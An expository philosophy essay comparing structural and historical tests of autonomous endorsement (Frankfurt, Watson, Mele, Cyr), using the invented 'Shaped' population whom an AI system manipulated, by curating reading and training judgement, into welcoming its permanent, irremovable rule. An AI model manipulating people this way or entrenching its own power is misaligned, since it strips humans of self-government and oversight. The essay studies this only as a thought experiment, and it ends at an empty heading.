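# Historical and structural tests of whether an endorsement was autonomous

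## The question, the terms and a running example

Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative* traces the word to ancient Greece, where it described self-governing city states; writers began to apply it widely to persons only in the Enlightenment. Philosophers today use it in roughly the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives as the general understanding: an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that are her own, not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Doctors appeal to autonomy when they ask for a patient's consent, and critics of advertising do so when they object to wants that a campaign created.

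Endorsement is the narrower notion of a person's approval, on reflection, of a desire, a value or an arrangement. If a smoker craves a cigarette but, after thinking it over, wishes she did not crave it, she has a desire she does not endorse. Her wish is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's own desires. If she thinks it over and is content to be a smoker, most people would leave her alone, since her approval seems to settle the matter.

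But approval has causes too. A hypnotist could give her both the craving and her contentment with it. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, grants that nobody is self-made, so influence alone cannot disqualify her approval. Philosophers need a way to tell the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) treats this as the question every account of autonomy tries to answer. Philosophers widely agree that the standard examples, brainwashing and addiction, threaten autonomy, but they agree very little about why.

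An endorsement is *manufactured* when someone or something produced it by a route that defeats autonomy. Anyone who makes that charge has to show both that the influence caused the endorsement and that the route was of a kind that defeats autonomy. Evidence that a campaign changed people's minds supports only the causal claim, because a good teacher also changes minds, without defeating autonomy.

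### The Open and the Shaped populations

In an invented example, 90% of people in each of two populations welcome a permanent arrangement under which an AI system makes all collective decisions, from taxes to war. Nobody can replace the system, so this is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot undo, even if they come to reject it.

Interviewers ask people in both populations whether they want the arrangement, whether they are glad to want it, whether it fits with the other things they care about, and what they would say to someone who objected. The answers match, including the share of people who give each reason and how sure they are. The answers are also sincere, so the populations match in their attitudes as well as in what they say. They form a matched pair, with the same present attitudes but different pasts.

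The Open population reached its view over thirty years of public argument, in which opponents published and organised, and people changed sides in both directions. A system brought the Shaped population to the same view by selecting what people read, rewarding approval and training their habits of judgement.

A person's reflective standards are the values and habits of reasoning by which she judges her own desires. When members of the Shaped population are asked to reconsider, they use standards that the system helped shape through training. Members of the Open population were also influenced by parents, schools and advertisers, and chose none of their earliest influences. Most readers will still feel that the Shaped population's welcome counts for less, and perhaps it does, but that judgment requires an explanation of why one set of influences discredits a welcome and the other does not.

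### Competence and authenticity

Accounts of autonomy usually include two kinds of conditions, competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to reason and to control oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes freedom from debilitating pathologies and systematic self-deception in competence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds everyday traits such as resolve, calmness and a good memory. Authenticity requires that the desire or value be the person's own.

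Either condition can fail while the other holds. A man in a blind panic may be unable to reason from values that are entirely his own, while someone under a subtle hypnotic suggestion may reason flawlessly from a preference that is not hers. The same two conditions apply to endorsements. An endorsement is autonomous when the person who gives it can reason and control herself well enough to assess what she is approving, and when both the approval and the standards behind it are her own.

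Members of the Shaped population might do as well as anyone on a test of logic or self-control, so the doubt about them is mostly about authenticity. But a system that trains habits of judgement could also damage competence, for instance by teaching people to stop thinking at a convenient point.

How much competence and authenticity a person needs depends on the kind of autonomy in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates basic autonomy, the status of being able to speak for oneself, from ideal autonomy, which few if any people attain. Any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous if they have no serious disorder and do not live under oppressive conditions. This limits how strict the tests that follow can be. If the Open population fails a test, most people arguing in ordinary conditions will fail it too, and a verdict against the Shaped population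 will carry little information.

### Freedom, welfare and the merits of the choice

Freedom of action concerns whether a person can do what she wants, while autonomy concerns whether the wants are her own. Christman illustrates the difference with hypnosis and subliminal messages, which change what a person prefers without stopping her from doing anything. The Shaped population could likewise have freedom of action without autonomy. No law forbids its members from writing a hostile pamphlet, but almost none of them want to. Once the arrangement begins, both populations equally lose the freedom to change their government, so that loss cannot be what distinguishes them.

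Welfare is also distinct from autonomy. Many philosophers count autonomy as a component of well-being, some because they think it good in itself and others because it reliably leads to a good life, but a life can lack it and still go well in other respects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of persuasive advertising which holds that advertising serves consumers' interests even if it thwarts their autonomy, because firms spend heavily only on products that people would have wanted anyway. Heavy marketing is a doubtful sign of quality, as the entry notes, but the defence is coherent, which it would not be if autonomy and interests were the same thing. An AI system might govern the Shaped population superbly for centuries, but that would not show how autonomous the original welcome was.

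On most accounts, autonomy also doesn't depend on whether the thing endorsed deserves endorsement. Content-neutral accounts set no limits on what an autonomous person may value, and some of their defenders accept that a person could autonomously choose the life of a slave. Substantive accounts do set limits, such as requiring an autonomous person to value autonomy. A defender of a substantive account might object to the arrangement itself, since it hands all collective self-government to a machine. If that objection works, it applies equally to the Open and Shaped populations.

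### Responsibility

Much of the debate over whether a person's past matters is about moral responsibility, roughly whether she is a fitting target for praise, blame, resentment or gratitude. John Martin Fischer, in his chapter for O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), describes the writings on responsibility and on autonomy as parallel literatures that have similar analyses and objections but surprisingly little contact. Results from one may not carry over to the other, because a person might be responsible for acting on a value without having acquired it autonomously. Suppose a man's parents drilled contempt for foreigners into him, and as an adult he cheats a foreign customer. He seems to deserve blame for the cheating even though he had no say in the contempt.

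Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, argues that many theories of autonomy count far fewer actions as autonomous than we hold people responsible for. She takes one case from the philosopher David Velleman. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference, his replies get sharper and sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had led him, without his noticing, to resolve to end the friendship. Velleman considers this a failure of autonomy because the outburst came from the man's resentment and not from the man himself. We would ordinarily still blame him for his rudeness. Velleman replies that the man had a duty to watch for such resentments and is to blame for neglecting it. Arpaly then changes the story so that the friend has been behaving worse and worse and the break is overdue. The man may now deserve some praise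 for the same outburst, and his neglect of a duty cannot explain why.

Fischer holds that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. If he is right, an argument that a manipulated person is not responsible for acting on an implanted value would also show that she does not act on it autonomously, but an argument that she is responsible would leave her autonomy undecided. Some theorists take responsible actions and autonomous actions to be almost the same, and for them an argument that she is responsible would also show that she acts autonomously.

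Philosophers dispute the verdicts on responsibility anyway. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, imagines a woman who became exceptionally nice through her own long effort. Overnight, someone replaces her values with those of a ruthless killer without her consent. Mele easily feels drawn to the verdict that she is not responsible for what she does that morning. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, holds that an agent's history cannot by itself remove responsibility, though it can reduce its degree. Even if Cyr is right and members of the Shaped population bear some responsibility for voting the arrangement in, their endorsement could still fail to be autonomous on Fischer's ordering.

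### Persons and single values

Autonomy can be a property of a whole person (global autonomy) or of her relation to one value, desire or trait (local autonomy). The standard example is addicted smokers, who are autonomous people in general but may be helpless about smoking. In *The Misguided Marriage of Responsibility and Autonomy*, Oshana (2002) thinks that people treat being an autonomous person as a condition of being responsible for an act because they conflate global and local autonomy.

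The question about the two populations is the local one of whether people's endorsement of this arrangement is autonomous. A member of the Shaped population could lack autonomy in this endorsement and still choose her trade, friends and religion as autonomously as anyone does. How many of her other choices also lacked autonomy would depend on how general her trained habits of judgement are.

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, adopts Mele's distinction between three questions about a single value: whether a person developed it autonomously, whether she possesses it autonomously afterwards, and whether she is autonomous in acting on it. Mele's example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. After succeeding, she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to get rid of the desire,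 but she can't. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously.

A lock-in only partly resembles Alice's position. Alice cannot get rid of a desire, whereas if the Open population's grandchildren turn against the arrangement, they will no longer endorse it and will lack only the power to act on their change of mind. This limits their freedom, but it does not change how autonomous the original endorsement was.

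### Structural and historical tests

A structural test of autonomy uses only facts about a person's present attitudes and how they fit together. Its input is what Mele calls an agent's internal condition, meaning all the psychological truths about her at a time that imply nothing about how she came to be that way. Two people with exactly the same internal condition therefore always get the same verdict. On the best-known version, Harry Frankfurt's, the desire that moves an agent has to be one she wants to be moved by. Other versions require her motives to agree with her judgements of value or with her long-term plans. Writers also call such theories internalist, structuralist or, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, current time-slice theories.

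A historical test also uses facts about how the person came to have her attitudes. Most versions still require some present competence. The historical requirement may be positive, calling for a certain kind of past, or negative, calling only for the absence of certain events, such as coercion or manipulation. On Mele's theory, the test is whether a value came about through a process that bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life. On Christman's, it is whether she accepts, or would accept, the process that produced the value. Any historical test can give different verdicts on two people with the same internal condition, because their histories may differ.

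So a structural test must either pass both the Open and the Shaped populations or fail both. A historical test may distinguish them, if someone can learn their histories and say which features count.

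## Tests that look at present attitudes

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) set out the best-known structural test. He offered it as an account of free will, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats it as an account of autonomy. The test makes sense of the idea that a desire can occur in a person, and even drive her to act, without being fully hers.

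### Frankfurt's test

The first step in the test is to identify the desire that moves the person to act. People want many things, and most of these desires never lead to action. Frankfurt uses "will" only for the desire that moves someone all the way to action, or would if the occasion came. If a man fully intends to work this afternoon but spends it reading the news, his will in this sense is the desire to read the news.

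The next step is to find out which desire the person wants to act on. Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition, which is narrower than a second-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving felt like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and might even arrange things so that he couldn't. He therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A man who wants to act on his desire to work rather than on his other desires has both.

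Finally, one compares the two. If the desire that moves the person is the one she wants to act on, she passes.

Frankfurt puts almost no conditions on how people form these volitions. The volitions need not express a moral view, and he allows that someone may form them capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. A person also doesn't have to struggle to bring their will into line with them, since some people who want to be kind simply are kind. So a person can pass his test with much less than what most people would call approval on reflection.

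### The three addicts

Frankfurt applies the test to three men who have the same addiction, with the same physiological basis. None of them can resist the craving.

The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and the desire to refrain is the one he wants to act on. He never does, so he fails the test. Frankfurt thinks this makes sense of such addicts' puzzling claim that the force moving them is not their own, even though the craving is literally theirs.

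The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him to act. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for any creature that has desires but no second-order volitions, which covers animals, small children and perhaps some adults. This addict may plan carefully to get the drug, and he may feel torn between taking it and leaving it alone, but he takes neither side. He cannot pass the test because he has no second-order volition to compare with his craving, and Frankfurt describes him as lacking free will by default.

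The willing addict is delighted to be an addict, and if the craving faded, he would try to revive it. He passes the test because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to act on.

Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Yet he holds that the addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because his second-order volition has made the craving his own. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds two conceptions of freedom here, a demanding one that requires that a person could have had a different will, and a weaker one that requires only that she has the will she wants. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt began with the demanding conception and later dropped it. Frankfurt's lectures in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005) support this reading, since he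 holds there that anyone who is wholehearted in what she does and wants has as much freedom as people can conceive of.

Theorists of autonomy have adopted the undemanding conception. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a strict coherentist view, an addict who does not object to his addiction is autonomous, even if he would be helpless to resist it.

### Judgements and plans

*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) compares the motive with the person's judgement of what is worth doing. Watson starts from the claim that people can want things they do not value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing at all to be said for doing it. In other cases, people value what they want but want it more strongly than they value it.

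Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would say, calmly and without deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. Combined with her factual beliefs, these values produce her judgements about what to do all things considered. He calls these values her valuational system. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act, and she acts freely to the extent that the two systems coincide. A kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree on this view because his desire to steal operates independently of his judgement.

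The unwilling addict also fails this test, provided he judges the drug bad for him, but Watson's version handles upbringing in a way that Frankfurt's does not. Watson describes a man who was raised to believe that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. The man expresses his aversion in moral language and feels guilty when he goes against it, so it looks like a value. Watson denies that it is one, because the man's own judgment no longer supports it. If someone else with the same upbringing still judges, after calm reflection, that marriage should be permanent, she holds a value and passes the test.

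But judgement may be the wrong standard of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes Frankfurt's remark that if he somehow concluded it was not desirable to seek his children's well-being, he would probably go on loving them and caring about their well-being. He would not feel alienated from the desire. If he is right about himself, his love rather than his judgement shows where he stands, and Watson's test gives the wrong answer.

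According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman's account also requires that what a person does be in harmony with her more or less long-term plans. The reasoning is that people persist over time, so a person's point of view is more than her current state of mind. Suppose a woman four years into medical training wakes up wanting to sail round the world, and for one morning is wholly glad of the desire. If she books a boat, she passes Frankfurt's test but fails one that considers her plans, unless she has also given up her plan to become a doctor.

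Only the plans she has now can count in a test of present attitudes. Requiring her to have held them for ten years would be a historical test, though a very minimal one.

### The regress of orders

Frankfurt uses second-order volitions to explain why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. Watson objects that a second-order volition is just another desire. Suppose a woman wants a second helping and wishes she did not want it. Frankfurt's test counts the wish as her own and the hunger as alien to her. But why should the wish have that status? If the answer is that she has a third-order desire in its favour, the same question applies to that desire, and so on. No human being has infinitely many levels of desire, and if the series stops, the highest desire lacks the support that was supposed to make the lower ones hers.

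Watson thinks that higher-order desires only add to the number of competing desires. He asks whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order volitions, having them but not caring which of them prevails. Nothing in the idea of a second-order volition rules this out. Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman raised the same problem in later papers, asking why the higher desire should count as the person's own.

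The objection is weaker against Watson's own test than against Frankfurt's, but it still has some force. One can ask why a person's judgements should represent her own view, just as one can ask this about her higher-order desires. Watson answers that a person cannot step back from all of her values at once. She can reject some only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint from which to judge. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere among her values, but it does not show that the values she relies on are sound.

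### Decisive commitment

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He granted that only common sense and perhaps fatigue keep a person from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he thought she could stop at a point that wasn't arbitrary. He wrote that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, if a man wants without reservation to concentrate on his work and is asked whether he also wants to want this, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise.

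Watson thought that this appeal to commitment was either a bare refusal to go on to higher orders of desire or an admission that orders of desire were beside the point. If commitment is what makes a desire a person's own, a person could just as well commit to a course of action as to a desire. He observed that people mostly ask themselves what is worth doing, and seldom which of their desires they would like to win.

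Frankfurt came to agree that a desire gains no authority simply from being of a higher order. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", as Rostbøll reconstructs it, he compares a person endorsing a desire with someone doing a sum. She could keep checking the total, but at some point she accepts it without reservation, expecting that any further accurate check would confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary, because she has no conflict or doubt. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she may not need that expectation, since people can settle on a belief while accepting that they might one day revise it. Dropping the requirement would help Frankfurt, because few people could honestly say that no further thought would change their minds about, for example, a permanent form of government.

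The comparison answers the charge of arbitrariness but is less successful on authority. Checking a sum is worthwhile because its right answer does not depend on who adds it up, so each check has some chance of catching a mistake. Frankfurt denies that the question of what to care about has such an answer. In his lectures he holds that things are important to a person only through what she in fact cares about. A higher-order check can therefore catch only a conflict with her other attitudes, and when she stops checking, she has established only that she found none. Even in arithmetic, someone who learned a faulty multiplication table will get the same wrong total at every check.

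Rostbøll adds Bratman's objection that a person can make a decision without identifying with it, in which case it is unclear why the decision should settle what she really wants.

### Satisfaction

Frankfurt's later reply, in "The Faintest Passion", does not appeal to decisions. The person must have a higher-order desire that endorses her motive and be satisfied with that desire. Satisfaction means having no interest in changing things, or, in the phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Because this absence is not a further attitude, such as a desire or a verdict, the question of whether she endorses it does not arise, and the regress ends.

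According to Rostbøll, Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction ends the regress of higher-order attitudes but brings the satisfied person very close to the wanton, who does not care about his will. Frankfurt writes that the satisfied person does not need to think, adopt or accept anything, and that she may know her condition could be better and not care. He tries to distinguish her from the wanton by requiring the absence of unrest to be reflective, so that it comes from her understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll replies that such an evaluation looks like a stance, which satisfaction was not supposed to require.

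Frankfurt may have a way out, because a person could review her motives without forming any new attitude that would itself need backing. Similarly, a man can look round a room, find nothing he wants to move and leave it as it is, and it seems strange to say that he must then approve of leaving it. Reviewing her motives still distinguishes the person from the wanton, but much then depends on how well she conducted the review, and satisfaction sets no standard for that.

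The standard is also low in another way, because Frankfurt's lectures allow a person to make a motive her own by consenting to it "in weary resignation". He describes the harmony he has in mind as acquiescence to oneself. Someone so worn down by long illness that she no longer minds anything would seem to qualify. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a later chapter on Frankfurt, partly defends him on the ground that his critics often miss his aim of avoiding passivity in how people care about what they care about. That may be his aim, but the resigned person still meets his standard.

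Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when no conflict remains among her higher-order volitions. As a requirement for autonomy, wholeheartedness may be too strict for some people even though it is too easy for others. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being, and conclude that wholeheartedness is not an ideal. Someone who both favours and fears a permanent arrangement may see it more clearly than someone who is content with it, so it would be strange for a test of autonomy to count her ambivalence against her.

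Rostbøll's remedy is to ask more about the willing addict. The man might believe that he takes the drug only because he really wants to, when his approval has adapted to a craving he could not get rid of. To rule this out, Rostbøll borrows conditions from the philosopher Richard Double: self-knowledge, a willingness to examine one's own desires critically, intelligence, control over one's mental states, and a single agent who has all of these. Most of these conditions concern competence, and one could check them without knowing the man's history. But Rostbøll also wants to know whether the addict approves of his craving only because he had no alternative, and one cannot find that out by examining his present attitudes, because it depends on what caused them.

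### What the tests do well

Of Frankfurt's two replies, satisfaction stops the regress more successfully, and decisive commitment comes nearer to explaining why a desire should count as the person's own. Neither shows that agreement among a person's attitudes is enough for autonomy. The tests can still be very useful, because the regress is a problem about what agreement proves, and disagreement is much better evidence that autonomy is lacking. When the unwilling addict says he is acting against his own wishes, we can believe that something has gone wrong with his self-government without a theory of infinite orders of desire.

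The tests detect conflicts that an observer would miss. The unwilling and the willing addict behave the same way, as do Watson's two people who stay married, but asking them what they think of their own motives reveals the difference.

These tests also don't require knowing how a person came by their values. Few people could give a reliable account of that, and most of the dead left no record of it. An investigator only has to find out what the person's attitudes are. This is still not easy because, as Frankfurt allows, desires can be unconscious and people can be wrong about what they want.

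Perhaps the strongest argument for a structural test is that it respects people who like what their upbringing made them. Frankfurt thinks a person's responsibility for her character depends on whether she takes responsibility for it by identifying with it, whoever or whatever produced it. He rejects Aristotle's view that we are responsible for our characters because we helped to produce them. A farmer's daughter might never have seriously considered any life but farming and, at fifty, still not want to change it. It would be insulting to tell her that her contentment doesn't count because she had no say in where it came from.

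### Both populations pass

Suppose a woman in the Shaped population voted for the AI system's permanent rule because she wanted the system to make collective decisions. When an interviewer asks whether she wants to act on this desire, she sincerely says that she does and that she is glad to have it. Her desire and her attitude towards it agree, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Her counterpart in the Open population has the same desire and attitude, and also passes.

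The variants make no difference. Each woman judges in a cool moment that the arrangement is best and can defend that judgement, as Watson requires. Each has built her plans around the arrangement, and neither feels restless about wanting it.

Suppose that, of the 90 people in every 100 who voted for the arrangement, 3 did so out of a dread of disorder that they wish did not influence them. Those 3 fail Frankfurt's test and the other 87 pass. The result is the same in both populations because their attitudes match. Requiring wholeheartedness would likewise exclude equal numbers of ambivalent voters from each.

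Requiring that people be able to have a different will could distinguish the populations if the training had left members of the Shaped population less able to change their minds. But that would be a present defect in competence, which an investigator could look for without knowing anything about the training.

If the system in the example had only rewarded people for approving of the arrangement, their endorsement might have failed these tests. Many of them might have been like Watson's man who recoils from divorce, drawn to the arrangement but unable to say what was good about it. But the system also trained their habits of judgement, so it left no such conflict.

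Frankfurt would probably not consider this result a flaw. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he supposes that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, and he concludes that both that person and the addict may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

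## When people with the same attitudes have different pasts

Frankfurt accepts the same verdict for both populations. Historical theorists think it must be wrong about one of them and argue that no structural test can avoid this error.

### The matched-pair argument

Let s(x) be the present state of a person x, meaning all her current attitudes and capacities and the relations among them. Let T(x) be the verdict that a test gives on her. If the test is structural, T is a function of s. For two people, A and B, the argument runs:

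1. s(A) = s(B), because A and B are a matched pair.
2. Therefore T(A) = T(B), for any structural test T.
3. A's endorsement is autonomous and B's is not.
4. Therefore T is wrong about A or wrong about B.

Step 2 holds no matter how many conditions the test sets on present attitudes. Replacing pass and fail with a score from 0 to 100 doesn't help the structuralist, because A and B would get the same score. She therefore has to reject step 3 for every matched pair that anyone can describe, since one true instance is enough to refute structuralism.

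The argument does not establish which facts about the past matter. Even an arbitrary rule, such as one that discredited every value acquired on a Tuesday, would distinguish between many pairs of people with the same attitudes but different pasts.

Some properties depend on the past, so two things that are exactly alike now can differ in whether they have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* gives the examples of a sunburn, which the sun must have caused, and a genuine dollar bill, which must have come from the government. A perfect copy made by anyone else is a forgery. Other properties, such as weight and shape, don't depend on how an object came to have them. Historical theorists think autonomy is like a sunburn, so two people who are exactly alike now could differ in autonomy. Structuralists think it is like weight. Both sides use imagined pairs of people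 to decide the matter.

### Mele's two pairs

Mele's best-known pair, the main example in Cyr's *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, is Ann and Beth, two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of critical reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers to instil Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase everything that competes with it. Beth now gladly stays at the office into the evening. Mele assumes that Ann does her work freely and suggests that Beth does not. If he is right, the difference must lie in how Beth came by her values.

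Any unease about Beth seems to be about where her values came from, or about the loss of the ones she had worked out for herself. It is unlikely to be disapproval of what she now values, since there is nothing wrong with loving philosophy.

De Marco and Cyr quote Mele's later pair of cases, which is about blame, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. When Chuck was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly, so he freely set out to harden himself, and succeeded. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sweet Sally, like the exceptionally nice woman in Mele's 2025 example, wakes up with a killer's values. A team of psychologists has erased her own values and implanted Chuck's, and she now wants to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, because the team left her memory intact, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly,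 and she kills him that afternoon. Many readers blame Chuck but not Sally.

Variants of the story help to show what this reaction depends on. In one, the psychologists give Chuck a character like Sally's original one, and he then does charitable deeds. Many people think he deserves no credit for them, so the verdict on Sally is not just leniency towards someone nice. In another, a freak electromagnetic storm changes Natalie exactly as the psychologists changed Sally. Anyone who excuses Natalie too cannot be reacting to a manipulator, because nobody manipulated her.

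Chuck built his own character and Sally had hers implanted. They differ in two historical respects, so comparing them can't show whether responsibility requires some self-making or only the absence of implanting. They also don't match exactly, because Sally remembers a lifetime of kindness. A structuralist could say that this memory gives her, unlike Chuck, a present reason to distrust her new desire. Mele claims only that Beth is Ann's twin "in the relevant respect". To satisfy step 1, the brainwashers would have to replace memories as well as values.

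It also matters whether the intuitions concern responsibility or autonomy. According to Cyr, Arpaly grants that the brainwashers violated Beth's autonomy but denies that this removes her responsibility for what she does. Fischer suggests that our intuitions about manipulated people track their autonomy and not their responsibility. On either view, someone could successfully defend structuralism about responsibility without refuting step 3 as a claim about autonomy.

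### Accepting the remade person

Frankfurt accepts that a thoroughly remade person can act from her own will. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011) quotes a 1975 passage in which he considers a "Devil/neurologist" who controls someone's mind. Frankfurt holds that she is not free if the manipulator keeps interfering, but he sees no reason to deny that she may act freely if the manipulator gives her a stable character and then leaves it more or less alone. In 2002 he wrote that someone given a new character by a manipulator is morally responsible for the conduct it leads to. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it does not matter whether those circumstances are natural forces or someone's design. He has said much the same of autonomy. When someone acts to gain a benefit or escape an injury, the origin of the conditions that led to the choice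 does not affect how autonomous it is.

So Frankfurt would say that Beth now runs her own life if the dean's team visited her once, but he might not if they came back every night to adjust her. The Shaped population could fall under the same exception if the system kept readjusting people's habits of judgement, though selecting what someone reads is much less intrusive than operating on their brain.

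Other structuralists accept similar results. Cyr cites Manuel Vargas, who considers a version of Beth whom someone makes evil for a single day, and judges her responsible for the evil she does that day. David Brink imagines a woman, Fig, whose psychosis leaves her unable to respond properly to reasons. A manipulation that bypasses her agency restores this ability, she then kills a man, and Brink holds her responsible. Fig's case is a problem for the view that bypassing always undermines self-government. A drug that ends a psychosis also bypasses the patient's reasoning, yet most people would say that it gave her back control of her life. A historicist can answer that restoring someone's capacities differs from choosing her values for her, but must then build that distinction into the test.

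Changes as sudden as Beth's also happen in ordinary life. Arpaly describes people who begin to value parenthood the moment an unwanted child is born, party-goers who become contented hard workers and put the change down to age, and atheists who find religion after extreme loneliness and pain. They didn't seek these changes, and many had no more chance than Beth to examine the causes. Most of us would still hold a new father responsible for how he treats his child, even if his devotion arrived overnight. Marcela Herdova goes further and argues that people cannot rationally and intentionally change their own values in major ways, because they cannot have the relevant reasons in advance. If manipulation removes responsibility, she thinks, so does any major change of character.

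Historicists can reply that the new father still has nearly all his old values and can use them to question the new one, whereas the brainwashers left Beth no values that compete with her new ones. This seems right about the father but may not cover every convert, because a thorough religious conversion can change a person's whole ranking of what matters, including what she counts as a good reason to doubt.

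*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* explains the intuitions differently. It argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility, and that the historicists' thought experiments raise puzzles about personal identity and involve clear wrongs to the person manipulated. If so, someone who feels that Beth is not to blame may really be noticing that the dean is to blame. This explanation is less convincing in the storm variant, because nobody wronged Natalie.

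The philosopher Michael McKenna defends structuralism by reversing an argument of Derk Pereboom's. Pereboom describes four versions of Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr summarise them:

- Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more selfish just before he decides.
- They programme him in advance to reason that way.
- He grows up in a selfish society that instils the same tendencies.
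- He acquires them in the ordinary way, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible when he is manipulated by the button. He finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either. McKenna starts from the ordinary Plum and argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible. If the cases don't differ in a relevant way, she should be equally undecided about the manipulated Plum.

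McKenna's reversal supports staying undecided about whether the manipulated Plum is responsible, not concluding that he is. It also depends on Pereboom's claim that the cases don't differ in any way relevant to responsibility, which most historicists reject. But historicists then have to say where in the sequence the difference arises. The selfish society is the hardest case to place because it instils Plum's values without anyone operating on his brain, much as the Shaped population's system did.

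### The luck of a first character

Cyr argues from constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is. Anyone who is responsible for anything must have had a first action for which she was responsible. She performed it from a character for which she was not yet responsible in any way, so it was entirely a matter of luck that she had that character. If responsibility is possible at all, people can therefore be responsible while acting from a character that is pure luck. Cyr then claims that such a person does not differ in any relevant way from Beth on the evening after her brainwashing. Both are healthy, rational and aware of what they are doing, and neither had a say in the values she acts on. So Beth can be responsible too.

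The argument can be adapted to autonomy. If a person ever endorses anything autonomously, there is a first time she does so, and she then judges by standards she has not yet autonomously endorsed.

Historicists have to find a relevant difference between Beth and a child. One candidate is that children's first responsible actions are trivial, but Cyr replies that we can change the story so that Beth tells her father a minor lie. Another is that Beth, as an adult, has greater capacities than a child, but if that mattered, it would make her more responsible. To remove such differences, Cyr imagines little Tony, who performs his first responsible action by being kind to his sister, and little Anton, an exact duplicate of Tony who does the same thing just after someone has manipulated him into having Tony's values. Cyr sees no basis for saying that Tony is responsible and Anton isn't.

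Mele sees a difference between Tony and Anton. Before his first responsible action, Tony could reflect on the consequences of what he did and change his behaviour. This gave him some control over his values, though too little to make him responsible for them. Anton had no such control over the values he acts on. Cyr replies in a later paper that control too limited to make someone responsible makes no difference to how lucky they are.

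Mele's reply seems stronger for autonomy than for responsibility. A four-year-old who stops hitting his sister because he sees that she is crying is too young to earn much credit, but he has taken some part in becoming gentle. If self-government develops gradually, it would be strange for these early efforts to count for nothing until he crosses a threshold. The luck argument succeeds against a historicist who requires people to have formed all of their standards autonomously, because nobody could meet that requirement. It has much less force against one who requires only that nobody implanted them, because the fact that nobody forms their first standards autonomously doesn't make implanted standards a person's own.

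Cyr has two further objections to Mele. The first is about a version of the case in which the brainwashers give Beth new values but leave alone what she values most. Mele allows that a year later she may have come to embrace the new values as part of a package that supports what she has always valued most, and that she is then responsible for acting on them. Cyr asks why she couldn't embrace them on the first morning. A plausible answer is that she hasn't yet lived the life they lead to, so she has little basis for judging it.

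Cyr's other objection concerns milder influence. Carl has resolved to give up snacks and usually resists his urges. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him one more urge of ordinary strength, and he gives in. Mele thinks Carl is plausibly responsible for eating the snack. But we could strengthen the message step by step until the case resembles Beth's, and Cyr objects that Mele's account seems to require a sudden jump from full responsibility to none.

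Cyr holds that history can reduce responsibility but not remove it. On this view, brainwashing leaves Beth slightly responsible, as a child is at first, and she becomes more responsible as she reflects on her new values and reworks them. Historicists could accept something similar without giving up much. If degrees of autonomy also depend on history, Ann and Beth should get different scores, and a structural test that gives them the same score is wrong about at least one of them. Applied to autonomy, Cyr's view would therefore support a version of the matched-pair argument that replaces "autonomous" with "more autonomous".

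### People who have no past

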